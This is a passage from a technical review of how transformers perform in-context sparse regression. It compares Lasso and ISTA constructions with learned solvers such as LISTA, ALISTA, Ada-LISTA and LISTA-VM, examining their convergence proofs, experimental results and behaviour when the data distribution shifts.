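Like Bai's construction, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a trained model would use a fixed list of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise says that approximation theorems in general concern the existence of functions and don't fully explain learning.

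### Constructions that need less depth

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, avoid the iterative solver. Their early ReLU-attention layers compute polynomial or spline features exactly, by multiplying entries of the prompt. A single linear-attention layer then predicts

(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x_query),

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. The weights store its inverse, so the layer doesn't have to solve a new system for each prompt. The depth doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, and two attention layers are enough for the simplest spline features.

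This shortcut works well only when there are many more examples than features, because the average of φφᵀ over the prompt differs from Σ. For standard normal features, the squared error is (p + 1)/n times the squared length of the coefficients, even without noise. With 3,200 features, reducing this factor to 1% takes about 320,000 examples. The Lasso's extra layers are therefore most useful when the prompt is short and there are many features.

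*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) builds on local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the examples near the query. The transformer's parameter count grows only as log n, where n is the number of examples, compared with n or a power of n in earlier work. For functions with smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives that exist), the error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)) in d dimensions, and no method has a better rate for this class. With α = 2, the error falls as n^(−0.8) in one dimension, faster than the 1/√n rate of the wave features. In 20 dimensions it falls as n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples.

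Like the paper by Bai's team, both papers bound the error of the network with the lowest training loss, but they don't prove that gradient descent reaches it.

### Paths as inputs

*Transformers with Signatures*, the November 2026 paper with the softmax construction, extends the approach to inputs that are paths, such as a price recorded over five minutes. It calculates features from the path's signature, a list of integrals that record how the coordinates move and in what order, before passing them to the transformer. For instance, a path that goes one unit right and then one unit up has the same total change as one that goes up first, but the second-level integral for "right before up" is 1 for the first path and 0 for the second.

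Linear combinations of enough signature features can approximate any continuous function on a suitably bounded set of paths. For paths with d coordinates and integrals up to level M, the construction uses p = (d + 1)^M features, so the list grows quickly. The main theorem bounds the expected squared error by

C₀(ε² + σ²·s·log(pn)/n + 1/(pn²)) + τ².

Here ε is the largest error of the best combination of at most s features, σ is the noise level, C₀ is a constant, and τ is the error allowed in the transformer's own calculations. τ can be as small as desired, but the number of layers grows as 1/τ³, so halving τ requires eight times as many layers.

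The second term falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. To get this faster rate, the theorem assumes that a few features are enough for every task and that the squared error is curved along nearly sparse directions. Unlike the argument for independent inputs, the theorem also covers examples that depend on each other, such as successive segments of one price series. Strong long-range dependence raises the number of examples required.

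The paper then tests a trained model on paths with 155 signature features, 16 of them active. The transformer has 12 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, which implies roughly 190 million parameters. It trained for a million steps on prompts of 32, 64 and 128 examples, with an extra loss that compared its estimated coefficients directly with the true ones. The table gives F₁ scores for finding the active features.

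| Examples | Lasso | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| 64 | 0.997 | 0.725 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 512 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper concludes that the transformer can effectively simulate the Lasso. The result at 64 examples counts against this, since the Lasso finds nearly all the active features there and the transformer doesn't, even though it was trained on prompts of that length. At the other lengths, any good sparse method might score similarly.

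On another task, the transformer does far better than the Lasso. Each label is the cost of carrying out a series of trades, and three unknown numbers determine how trading moves the price. From a single example, a two-layer transformer with signature features explains 93% of the variance in the query's cost, while the Lasso on the same features explains 18%. With 16 examples, the figures are 99% and 91%. Two layers allow few iterations of a solver, and one example can't determine 258 coefficients, so the model must be using what it learned in training about likely cost functions. It also outperforms the Lasso on two families of price effects that were absent from training.

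Signature features contribute little to that result, since a similar transformer without them also explains 93% from one example. They matter more for predicting option payoffs from real price paths. With 32 examples, the normalised error is 0.023 for the transformer with signature features, 0.103 for the better of two transformers that read the raw path, and 0.467 for the Lasso on signatures.

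## Can transformer layers implement a learned solver that needs fewer steps?

Transformer layers can implement a learned solver that needs fewer steps, at least in theory, if the prompt is long enough. Such a solver has the same form as ISTA, but training sets its matrices and thresholds so that a few steps give a good answer. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* constructs transformer layers that run such a solver and proves that the error falls by a constant factor with every layer. However, the proof requires far more than ten examples in the prompt, and the fast convergence it establishes comes from changing the threshold between layers, not from a learned matrix.

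### LISTA, the first learned solver

*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) describes small image patches as combinations of a few patterns from a fixed list. This is a Lasso problem in which y holds a patch's pixels and the columns of X are the patterns, so X is the same for every patch. Solving it separately for each patch was too slow for real-time use.

Their starting point was another way of writing the ISTA step:

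wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θ(A y + B wᵏ), with A = (1/L)Xᵀ, B = I − (1/L)XᵀX and θ = λ/L.

LISTA (learned ISTA) keeps the first equation but learns A, B and θ from data. It runs a fixed number of steps, which makes it a neural network with one layer per step. Gradient descent trains the weights so that the last layer's output is close to the Lasso solution, which a slower solver computes in advance for the training patches. In the original version, all steps share weights. Later versions usually give each layer its own weights and train the output to match the true w* instead of the Lasso solution.

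Gregor and LeCun argued that LISTA can be faster than ISTA because it only has to work for the kind of y it was trained on, whereas ISTA has to work for any y. They also warned that LISTA may not converge to the right answer if it runs for more steps than in training. According to *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), trained networks with 10 to 20 layers match ISTA's accuracy in 10 to 100 times fewer steps.

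LISTA can't do in-context regression, because it receives only y, and everything about X is stored in A and B. In the three-coefficient example, the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the labels (2, 2) come from the coefficients (0, 0, 2). If the inputs were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the same labels would come from (0, 2, 0), but LISTA would give the same answer in both cases.

### What changing the thresholds achieves

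Even without new matrices, better thresholds can make ISTA much faster. In the same example, the gradient step can stay at 1/3 while the thresholds are 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on, each two-thirds of the one before.

| Step | Threshold | After the gradient step | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | (0.667, 0.667, 1.333) | (0, 0, 0.667) |
| 2 | 0.444 | (0.444, 0.444, 1.556) | (0, 0, 1.111) |
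| 3 | 0.296 | (0.296, 0.296, 1.704) | (0, 0, 1.407) |
| 12 | 0.008 | (0.008, 0.008, 1.992) | (0, 0, 1.985) |

Suppose that w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is too small by e. The gradient step then raises w₁ and w₂ by e/3 and w₃ by 2e/3. A threshold of e/3 sets w₁ and w₂ back to zero and halves the increase in w₃, so the new error is 2e/3. Since the initial error is 2, the error after K steps is 2·(2/3)^K, or about 0.015 after 12 steps. The prediction for the query (1, 1, 0) is correct from the first step. ISTA with λ = 0.3 still predicts 0.4 at step 12, and its estimate of w₃ never gets closer to the correct value of 2 than 1.85.

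A threshold θ corresponds to a penalty λ = 3θ here, so the penalty falls from 2 to about 0.02 over the twelve steps. Chen and colleagues also describe learned thresholds as a path of Lasso penalties. A decreasing penalty avoids much of the trade-off between speed and accuracy that comes with a fixed penalty.

A learned threshold schedule also removes an obstacle for a 12-layer transformer, since plain ISTA's small thresholds move the estimate too slowly. To recover w* from a typical ten-example prompt, the thresholds across all layers must add up to at least 0.27. With the Lasso penalty that Garg's team used, the thresholds of twelve ISTA steps add up to only 0.02, while a learned schedule could reach 0.27 in its first layer.

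However, whether this schedule works depends on the size of the coefficients. If the true coefficients were (0, 0, 4), the first threshold would be too small and would leave w₁ and w₂ at 2/3. They would stay there, because each later gradient step adds exactly what the next threshold removes. The estimate would approach (2/3, 2/3, 10/3), which fits both examples but predicts 4/3 for a query whose label is 0. With a true coefficient of 1, the same schedule works, and the error after 12 steps is again about 0.015. Starting with thresholds that are too large is therefore much less harmful than starting with ones that are too small. A solver can learn a suitable scale from its training tasks.

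The position of the non-zero coefficient matters too. For w* = (2, 0, 0), the first gradient step gives (2/3, 0, 2/3), and no threshold can remove the third coefficient without also removing the first. Plain ISTA with a small penalty eventually gets this case right, but a fast solver needs a different matrix.

### Which matrices does a learned solver need?

Chen and colleagues proved that if a LISTA network recovers every s-sparse w* from noiseless labels as its number of layers grows, then θ must approach zero and B must approach I − AX. This is because further layers must leave the estimate at w* once it gets there, so S_θ(A X w* + B w*) has to be close to w*. A 16-layer LISTA network that they trained without these constraints followed the same pattern.

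Replacing B by I − AX gives their solver, LISTA-CP:

wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θₖ( wᵏ − Cₖᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) ).

The learned matrix Cₖ has the same shape as X, and ISTA is the special case Cₖ = X/L. Chen et al. prove that if the labels are noiseless and w* is sufficiently sparse, some choice of Cₖ and θₖ makes the error shrink geometrically from the first layer. With noisy labels, the error levels off at a value proportional to the noise.

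The argument resembles the one for the small example. Suppose all layers use the same C, the diagonal entries of CᵀX are 1, and the others are at most μ in absolute value. Suppose also that the current estimate is zero outside the support and its absolute errors sum to E.

1. Before thresholding, each coefficient outside the support is at most μE in absolute value. A threshold of μE sets it back to zero.
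2. Each coefficient on the support loses its own error, picks up at most μ times the errors of the others, and then shrinks by at most μE.
3. Added up over s positions, the new error is at most (s − 1)μE + sμE = (2s − 1)μE.

The error therefore shrinks at every step if (2s − 1)μ is below 1. This condition requires C to make the off-diagonal entries of CᵀX small.

This suggests computing C directly from X instead of learning it, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, proposed. Their solver learns only a step size γₖ and a threshold θₖ for each layer:

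wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θₖ( wᵏ − γₖ Cᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) ).

C minimises the sum of the squared entries of CᵀX, subject to the diagonal entries of CᵀX being 1. This problem is convex, and it has a simple solution when the rows of X are linearly independent. If Xᵢ is the i-th column of X, the i-th column of C is (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xᵢ, rescaled so that its inner product with Xᵢ is 1.

In the small example, the columns of C are (1, −½), (−½, 1) and (½, ½), and every off-diagonal entry of CᵀX is ½ or −½. (Liu's team first scale the columns of X to length one, but the argument works without this.) With a step size of 1 and a threshold of half the current error, the error halves at each step, whichever coefficient is non-zero. For w* = (2, 0, 0), the first step now gives (2, −1, 1) before thresholding and (1, 0, 0) after. After twelve steps, the error is 0.0005.

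Liu and colleagues tested ALISTA with a 250 × 500 matrix and vectors with about 50 non-zero entries. ALISTA was about as accurate as an improved LISTA-CP of the same depth and trained in six minutes instead of an hour and a half. The trained thresholds also followed the theory, with θₖ/γₖ roughly proportional to the largest total absolute error among the test vectors at layer k.

The method works on problems far outside those its theory covers. Because CᵀX has rank at most n and d ones on its diagonal, μ can't be smaller than √((d/n − 1)/(d − 1)). For a 250 × 500 matrix, this bound is 0.045, so the condition on (2s − 1)μ allows at most 11 non-zero entries, not 50. For ten examples and d = 20, the smallest possible μ is 0.23, which allows at most two non-zero entries. Garg's task has three, so no C can satisfy the condition at that prompt length.

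LISTA-CP is also specific to one X. Its update contains X explicitly, but training fits Cₖ to the X in the training data. ALISTA can recompute C for a new X, but this requires inverting XXᵀ. Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to produce C for matrices that differ only slightly from a fixed one.

### Building a learned solver into transformer layers

In a prompt, X changes every time while the transformer's weights stay fixed. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* deals with this through a solver called LISTA-VM, for "varying measurements":

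wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θₖ( wᵏ − (1/(2n + 1)) Mₖ Xᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) ).

The learned matrix Mₖ is d × d. In effect, XMₖᵀ/(2n + 1) replaces LISTA-CP's Cₖ, combining X from the prompt with Mₖ from the weights.

By the argument above, MₖXᵀX/(2n + 1) should be close to the identity, and a fixed Mₖ can achieve this for nearly all long prompts. XᵀX/n is the average of xxᵀ over the examples, and with many examples it approaches the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. Σ is the same for every prompt, so Mₖ can be set to 2Σ⁻¹. In LISTA-CP, by contrast, each row of Cₖ belongs to one particular example, so a fixed Cₖ can't work when the examples change.

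The construction gives every example two tokens, one without its label and one with it:

(xᵢ, 0, w, 1) and (xᵢ, yᵢ, w, 0).

The query token has the form (x_query, 0, w, 1). For d = 20, each token holds 42 numbers. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the unlabelled token at position 2n + 1 has access to exactly n labels. It stores the estimate based on those n examples, so a single pass gives an estimate for every prompt length.

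Each layer has four attention heads, which use ReLU instead of softmax:

- Two heads compute ReLU(−w·xⱼ) and ReLU(w·xⱼ), where w is the current token's estimate, and multiply them by Mₖxⱼ and −Mₖxⱼ. Their sum is −(w·xⱼ)Mₖxⱼ. A large negative constant switches these heads off at unlabelled tokens.
- The other two heads do the same with ReLU(yⱼ) and ReLU(−yⱼ), and their sum is yⱼMₖxⱼ.

Together, the heads contribute −Mₖxⱼ(w·xⱼ − yⱼ) for each example, and the attention layer divides the total by the token's position, 2n + 1. This is the change LISTA-VM makes before thresholding. Two heads would be enough, because Bai's construction computes the whole residual in a single inner product.

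The MLP then applies soft-thresholding to the slot that holds w, with the same four ReLU terms as in Bai's construction. (With the biases printed in the appendix, it would subtract θ from every coefficient, whatever its sign. Reversing the sign of the last bias corrects this.)

### The convergence guarantee

Theorem 5.1 assumes noiseless labels, inputs of limited length and ‖w*‖₁ ≤ b. It requires at least

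N₀ = 8(4s − 2)² · log(ds/δ) / c

examples, where c is an unspecified constant that depends on the input distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimate and w* after K layers is then at most b·e^(−αK), where

e^(−α) = 1 − (2/3)γ + γ(2s − 1)√(log(d/δ)/(cn)) + γ√(log(s/δ)/(cn)).

The number γ scales the gradient step. The theorem allows values up to 3/2, but a condition in the proof limits γ to about 1. For γ = 1, s = 3, d = 20, δ = 0.05 and n = N₀, each layer multiplies the error bound by about 0.52, so 12 layers reduce it by a factor of more than 2,000. ISTA's general bound falls only as 1/K, where K is the number of iterations.

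The same weights also work for any longer prompt up to the maximum length. If the non-zero coefficients always lie within a known subset of positions, a small change to the weights keeps all other coefficients at zero, and the size of the subset replaces d in the formulas. Plain ISTA cannot learn such a pattern from earlier tasks.

### From coefficients to a prediction

The transformer still has to multiply its estimate w by the query x_query. Both are in the query's token h, but a standard linear read-out computes v·h for a fixed vector v, so it can't multiply one part of h by another. Theorem 5.2 compares two solutions to this problem.

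A *query read-out* computes hᵀVx_query, where the matrix V selects the slot containing w, so the result is w·x_query. The prediction error is at most a constant times e^(−αK). The read-out needs the query as a second input, which changes the architecture slightly.

With a *linear read-out*, an extra attention layer does the multiplication. The stated error bound is, up to constants,

(1 − 2γ/3)^K + (K/√n)(1 − 2γ/3)^(K−1).

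The second term arises because the extra layer averages over the estimates in earlier tokens, which are based on fewer examples. This term shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Bai's construction avoids this problem because all its tokens hold the same estimate.

The linear bound is less well supported than the other bound. It holds with probability 1 − nδ − δ′, where δ′ is the probability that the extra head is active at the wrong tokens. The paper gives no upper limit for δ′, and it may be large. The proof requires the head to be inactive at the first N₀ tokens and active at a fixed fraction of the total. But once the later estimates are all close to w*, their products with the query are nearly equal, so the head should be active at almost all of those tokens or at almost none.

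### How long does the prompt have to be?

For s = 3, d = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives N₀ ≈ 5,700/c, where c describes how quickly averages over the examples converge. For standard normal inputs, c is at most 1/4 because x² has variance 2. The theorem therefore requires more than 22,000 examples, while the paper's experiments use ten.

The proof contains a small error, and correcting it makes the requirement slightly larger. The proof has to control about d² pairs of columns at once, so the log d in the formula should be 2·log d. This increases the total by less than half.

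Most of the 22,000 comes from loose bounds, so a direct estimate is more informative. The argument works only if every off-diagonal entry of XᵀX/n is smaller than a fifth of the smallest diagonal entry on the support, since 2s − 1 = 5. Off-diagonal entries have a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the largest of the 190 is typically about three times that, so the condition starts to hold at around 250 examples. Ordinary least squares recovers w* exactly from 20 noiseless examples, so at d = 20 the theorem applies only to prompts long enough that recovery doesn't depend on sparsity. By the same estimate, the theorem starts to cover prompts with fewer examples than coefficients when d is above roughly 600.

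N₀ also grows faster with s than the classical theory requires. It scales as s²·log d, while basis pursuit needs a number of examples proportional to s·log(d/s). When d = 20, going from three non-zero coefficients to six multiplies (4s − 2)² by 4.8 but s·log(d/s) by only 1.3. The square comes from the worst case in the proof, where the disturbances from all the other coefficients have the same sign and add up, though in a typical prompt many of them cancel. Each disturbance is of order 1/√n, so keeping the sum of s of them small takes about s² examples in the worst case.

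LISTA-VM may still work on short prompts, just as ALISTA handled about 50 non-zero entries when its theory allowed only 11. But the theorem can't explain a transformer's accuracy on a prompt of ten examples.

### Does learned curvature explain the speed?

The paper attributes the fast rate to curvature. It describes Mₖ as an approximation to the inverse of the Hessian XᵀX, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by this inverse, so it takes longer steps in directions where the error is flat. If Mₖ did the same, a trained transformer would be running a more powerful algorithm than ISTA.

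The proof in Appendix D doesn't use any such matrix. It sets M = (2/σ²)I, where σ² is the smallest variance of any input coordinate, and a multiple of the identity only changes the length of the step. For standard normal inputs, the solver is

wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θₖ( wᵏ − (2γ/(2n + 1)) Xᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) ).

This is ISTA with a step size of about γ/n and thresholds that shrink geometrically. The proved speed-up has the same source as in the small example, which used ISTA's own matrices.

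Other values of M could still help in practice, but it is hard to see how they would for Garg's task. All its coordinates have the same distribution, so there is no reason for a fixed M to favour some directions over others. The useful curvature also differs between prompts. With ten examples and d = 20, XᵀX has ten zero eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors change with the inputs, so no fixed matrix can approximate an inverse for all these prompts.

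Curvature matters when the input coordinates have unequal variances. In that case, the proof's choice of M makes the steps too long for the coordinates with larger variances, which violates one of the proof's conditions. A diagonal M with entries 2/σᵢ² would fix this and would contain information about curvature.

The proof's step size would also be too large for short prompts. For ten examples and d = 20, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is typically a little under 50, so a fixed step is safe only up to about 0.04. With γ = 1, the proof's formula gives 2/21, or about 0.095. A trained solver would probably have to use smaller steps, and therefore different thresholds.

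The proof uses thresholds proportional to ‖w*‖₁, which varies between prompts, so fixed weights can't encode them. Replacing ‖w*‖₁ with an upper bound b, as in ALISTA, solves this because thresholds that are somewhat too large only slow the solver down. Normally distributed coefficients have no upper bound, so b could cover most prompts but not all.

### Earlier solvers for changing matrices

The paper presents the ability to handle a new X as an advantage over earlier learned solvers, which is correct for LISTA and LISTA-CP. The paper excluded ALISTA from its training on varying matrices on the grounds that computing C for each X would be a non-convex problem, but ALISTA's own version of that problem is convex and has the closed-form solution given above.

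There was also already a learned solver for exactly this purpose, which the paper doesn't cite. Aberdam, Golts and Elad (2020), in *Ada-LISTA*, built a network that takes both X and y as inputs:

wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θₖ( wᵏ − γₖXᵀPᵀPXwᵏ + γₖXᵀRᵀy ).

All layers share the learned n × n matrices P and R. If both are the identity, the update is ISTA with a separate step size and threshold for each layer. For a simplified version with a single learned matrix, Aberdam and colleagues prove geometric convergence for every X that satisfies a condition like the one on CᵀX above. If the solver works for one X, it also works when the columns of X are reordered.

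In the hardest test of Ada-LISTA, every training example had its own random 50 × 70 matrix. With four non-zero coefficients, Ada-LISTA improved on ISTA and FISTA about as much as a LISTA network that handled only one matrix. The advantage shrank with eight and twelve non-zero coefficients. These networks learned to reproduce Lasso solutions, so the test measures how fast they solve the Lasso, not whether they can be more accurate than it.

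The result also qualifies Gregor and LeCun's explanation of why LISTA is fast. When X is random, the label vectors have no preferred directions, so the network can't specialise in a narrow range of y. It can still use the fact that y combines only a few columns of X, which Aberdam and colleagues conclude is enough for faster convergence.

The table counts the learned numbers for d = 20, n = 10 and 12 steps.

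| Solver | Learned weights | Count | Can X change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISTA (original) | A, B and d thresholds, shared by all steps | 620 | No |
| LISTA-CP | Cₖ and θₖ | 2,412 | No |
| ALISTA | γₖ and θₖ | 24 | Only if C is recomputed |
| Ada-LISTA | P, R, γₖ and θₖ | 224 | Yes, for fixed n |
| LISTA-VM | Mₖ and θₖ | 4,812 | Yes, for any sufficiently large n |

LISTA-VM suits in-context learning better than Ada-LISTA because the size of its weight matrices doesn't depend on the number of examples. Ada-LISTA's matrices P and R have a row and a column for each example, so they fix the prompt length, and they can treat the first example differently from the second even though the order is arbitrary. If P, R and Mₖ are all multiples of the identity, the two solvers differ only in how they scale the step. For standard normal inputs, a 12-layer solver of this kind has 24 numbers to learn, a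 step size and a threshold for each layer.

Some transformers include a sparse solver by design. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the MLP in each layer of an image network with an ISTA-type step meant to make the token vectors sparse. As in LISTA, the step's matrix is a learned weight that stays the same for every input. In-context regression instead puts the matrix in the prompt, so attention has to bring it into the calculation.

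## Do trained transformers perform like the learned solver when the data change?

When every prompt has a new measurement matrix, trained transformers are more accurate than LISTA-VM, and far more accurate than learned solvers fitted to a single matrix. But every training prompt had a new matrix too, so this doesn't show how well the models perform on data unlike their training data. The little evidence on that for models trained on sparse tasks suggests that they depend on the sparsity level of their training tasks more than a Lasso solver would.

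### Twelve layers against twelve steps

The 2024 paper that introduced LISTA-VM used the same noiseless task as Garg and colleagues, with d = 20, s = 3 and ten examples per prompt. The researchers trained two 12-layer transformers. The smaller one follows the proof's layout, with ReLU attention, four heads and 42 numbers per token. The other is a GPT-2 model with eight heads and 256 numbers per token, the same size as Garg's.

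All the solvers in the comparison ran 12 steps, one for each transformer layer. ISTA and FISTA need no training. LISTA, LISTA-CP and ALISTA trained on one random matrix, with 50,000 new sparse vectors in each epoch. LISTA-VM trained on 100 new matrices per epoch, with 500 sparse vectors for each.

When the test matrix was new, GPT-2 had the lowest error, followed by the small transformer and then LISTA-VM. FISTA and ISTA came next, and the three classical learned solvers had the highest error. When the test matrix was the one they had been trained on, those three solvers were about as accurate as the small transformer, which gets the matrix only from the prompt.

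The team also retrained LISTA and LISTA-CP on varying matrices, in the same way as LISTA-VM. The errors of LISTA and LISTA-CP stayed around 3 throughout training, while LISTA-VM's fell to about 0.68. The labels have variance 3, so an error of 3 is no better than always predicting zero. These errors are not normalised, so the table puts them on the same scale as Garg's results for the same task.

| Method, ten examples | Squared error | Normalised error |
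|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 3 | 1 |
| LISTA and LISTA-CP, retrained on varying matrices | about 3 | about 1 |
| Minimum-norm least squares | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| LISTA-VM, 12 steps | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Garg's transformer | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Lasso, run to convergence | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Exhaustive search | 0 | 0 |

LISTA's result was unavoidable because its only input is the labels. Flipping the signs of both a column of X and its coefficient leaves the labels unchanged, and both versions are equally likely, so the best estimate of the coefficients from the labels alone is zero. LISTA-CP uses X only to compute the residuals.

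### Speed or accuracy?

The paper's comparison leaves out the Lasso run to convergence. With the penalty that Garg's team used, ISTA can't get below a squared error of about 1.3 in 12 steps, but given enough steps it reaches the Lasso's 0.24, about a third of LISTA-VM's error. The GPT-2 model would probably do about as well as the Lasso, since Garg's transformer is the same size and was trained on the same task. Beating ISTA and FISTA at 12 steps therefore shows that a method needs few successive stages, not that it needs fewer examples.

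The transformers also trained on far more matrices than LISTA-VM. Each transformer trained on 64 new prompts per step for a million steps, or 64 million matrices, while LISTA-VM's 340 epochs contained 17 million problems but only 34,000 matrices. However, the baselines trained directly on the error in the coefficients, while the transformers trained on the error in the labels. For standard normal queries the two losses have the same average, but the coefficient loss is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which query is drawn. The transformers also had to predict from prompts of every length up to ten. It is hard to say which side these differences favour overall.

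The small transformer can represent LISTA-VM, at least with a query read-out, so it should do no worse if training works well. It is also much more flexible, with about 250,000 weights in its attention layers alone if each head has three full 42 × 42 matrices, compared with LISTA-VM's 4,812 learned parameters. The transformer's lower error could come from a better-trained version of the same algorithm or from a different algorithm.

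The comparison left out two stronger baselines, Ada-LISTA and ALISTA with its matrix C recomputed for each prompt. The team ran ALISTA with the C computed for its training matrix, so ALISTA's poor result on new matrices is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

### When the support is always in the first ten positions

In another test, the non-zero coefficients were always among the first ten positions, in both training and testing. Both transformers improved greatly, while the baselines hardly changed. Setting the other ten columns of X to zero gave LISTA-VM the same information and reduced its error to about 0.07, almost ten times lower than before and close to the small transformer's. The transformers had evidently learned the restriction from their training tasks.

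However, this problem is much easier than the original one. Ten noiseless examples give ten equations for ten unknown coefficients, so ordinary least squares on the first ten columns recovers w* exactly, without requiring sparsity within those ten positions. LISTA-VM's remaining error of 0.07 comes from stopping after 12 steps.

Standard LISTA-VM could also have learned the restriction. If the last ten rows of every Mₖ are zero, the last ten coefficients stay at zero, which has the same effect as removing their columns from X. The description of the experiment implies that LISTA-VM was trained on the restricted tasks. If so, it failed to improve because training didn't find a solution that uses the pattern, not because a fixed solver can't use it.

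A model that relies on such a pattern is likely to fail when the pattern changes. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) discusses earlier experiments in which transformers failed on coefficient vectors orthogonal to those in training. Vectors supported on the last ten positions are orthogonal to those supported on the first ten. The restricted LISTA-VM would predict zero for every such task, whereas a Lasso solver treats all positions alike. The transformers might do no better than LISTA-VM, but the team tested them only with the restriction in place.

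The same 2025 paper also trained models on dense regression with coefficient vectors inside a cone around one direction. The models generalised to vectors outside the cone once its angle, measured from its axis, reached about 120 degrees. The threshold was about the same with two, three and ten layers, so adding layers did not make up for a narrow range of training tasks.

### Does the read-out matter?

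The LISTA-VM paper compares three read-outs on the small transformer: a linear read-out, a learned query read-out, and a query read-out fixed to the matrix used in the proof. The two query read-outs gave almost the same error. The linear read-out had a higher error on short prompts, but the difference nearly disappeared on longer ones.

The theorem predicts this pattern, although its guarantee requires more than 22,000 examples. We would expect the same pattern from many other algorithms, because with a linear read-out the layers themselves have to multiply the estimate by the query, however the estimate was produced. The fixed read-out is a little more informative, because it computes the prediction from the slot that holds w in the proof. Training can therefore make that slot hold something that works as a coefficient vector, at least after the last layer.

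### More non-zero coefficients than in training

The clearest evidence on a change in sparsity comes from Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni's *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained transformers the same size as Garg et al.'s on about a billion prompts with d = 20. One was trained only on tasks with two non-zero coefficients, another only on dense tasks, and a third on an equal mixture of the two. They tested all three after 16 in-context examples on tasks with s non-zero coefficients, for every possible s, and divided the labels by √s so that the labels didn't grow with s.

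The model trained only on sparse tasks did poorly on dense ones. A Lasso solver would also do worse than least squares there, but not by much. With 16 examples, minimum-norm least squares has a normalised error of 0.20 on dense tasks, and by a rough calculation basis pursuit has about 0.3. A method that looks for the best pair of coefficients would have an error of at least 0.6, because even the two largest of twenty normal coefficients contain only about 40% of the total squared length. Yadlowsky and colleagues plot the model's errors but don't give exact values, which would help to show whether it behaves more like Lasso or like a search for the best pair.

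The mixture model did about as well as the specialised models across the whole range of sparsity. The team measured how far its predictions were from each specialised model's. They were nearly identical to the sparse model's on very sparse tasks and to the dense model's on very dense tasks. On tasks with about three to seven non-zero coefficients, they fell in between.

A Lasso solver would not need to change its method there. By the formula of Amelunxen and colleagues, basis pursuit needs about ten examples to recover four non-zero coefficients and about 13 to recover six. With 16 examples, it starts to fail at around nine non-zero coefficients. A Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture would switch to least squares much earlier, at three non-zero coefficients, because no pair of columns then fits the labels exactly and the task must be dense under the training distribution. The transformer's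 gradual switch falls between these two, closer to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

On tasks with three to six non-zero coefficients, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training mixture would have an error of 0.20, while the Lasso would usually recover the coefficients almost exactly. The Lasso does better because it doesn't assume that s is either 2 or 20. Transformers also don't always predict well on tasks that fall between the types they were trained on. In one dimension, Yadlowsky's team trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, and it made erratic predictions for weighted sums of the two.

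Exploiting sparsity also seems to require a larger network than dense regression does. In the same mixture, a model with 1.2 million parameters matched the 9.5-million-parameter one on dense prompts but was clearly worse on sparse ones. This may partly explain why GPT-2 beat the small transformer in the LISTA-VM experiments.

### Rescaled labels and inputs

Nearly all tests of other kinds of change use models trained on dense regression, but their results still help us predict how a sparse solver would behave.

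If all the labels double, the Lasso with a fixed λ returns twice the coefficients it would have found on the original labels with λ/2. Doubling the inputs while w* stays the same is equivalent to dividing λ by four. Neither change does much harm when λ is small and the solver runs to convergence.

A solver that takes a fixed number of steps of fixed size is much more fragile. Doubling the inputs multiplies the eigenvalues of XᵀX by four, so a step size that was small enough before may now overshoot. The construction by Bai and colleagues still solves the Lasso when s, the noise or the correlations change, as long as the largest eigenvalue and the length of the Lasso solution stay within its limits.

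Garg's team rescaled the coefficients and the inputs for their dense model, with these errors at 40 examples:

| Factor | Coefficients rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The model is far more sensitive to the inputs than to the coefficients, as gradient descent with fixed steps would be. But the size of the coefficients wouldn't affect plain gradient descent on the squared error, so that method doesn't explain the jump to 0.0278.

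Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, offers a possible explanation. In noiseless polynomial regression, models that were nearly perfect on their training distribution became much less accurate when the inputs or functions changed. One cause was the final normalisation layer, which limits the size of the last hidden vector and therefore of the predicted label, however large the true label is. The other was that attention concentrated on a few examples. Bai's construction has no normalisation and gives every example a weight that depends on its residual, so it would have neither problem.

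A sparse model could be more sensitive than a dense one to larger coefficients, because thresholds learned for small coefficients may be too low to remove the wrong ones. Smaller coefficients should be less of a problem.

### Correlated inputs

A converged Lasso solver still minimises its objective when inputs are correlated, but its solution may be further from w* and ISTA may need many more steps. Garg's team tested their dense model on inputs whose covariance had eigenvalues proportional to 1/i², with the largest 400 times the smallest. The model matched least squares up to ten examples, but then its error levelled off. Yang and colleagues found that their looped model, also trained on dense tasks, handled this change better than the standard transformer but did worse when they tripled the inputs. They concluded that it had learned a method specific to its training distribution.

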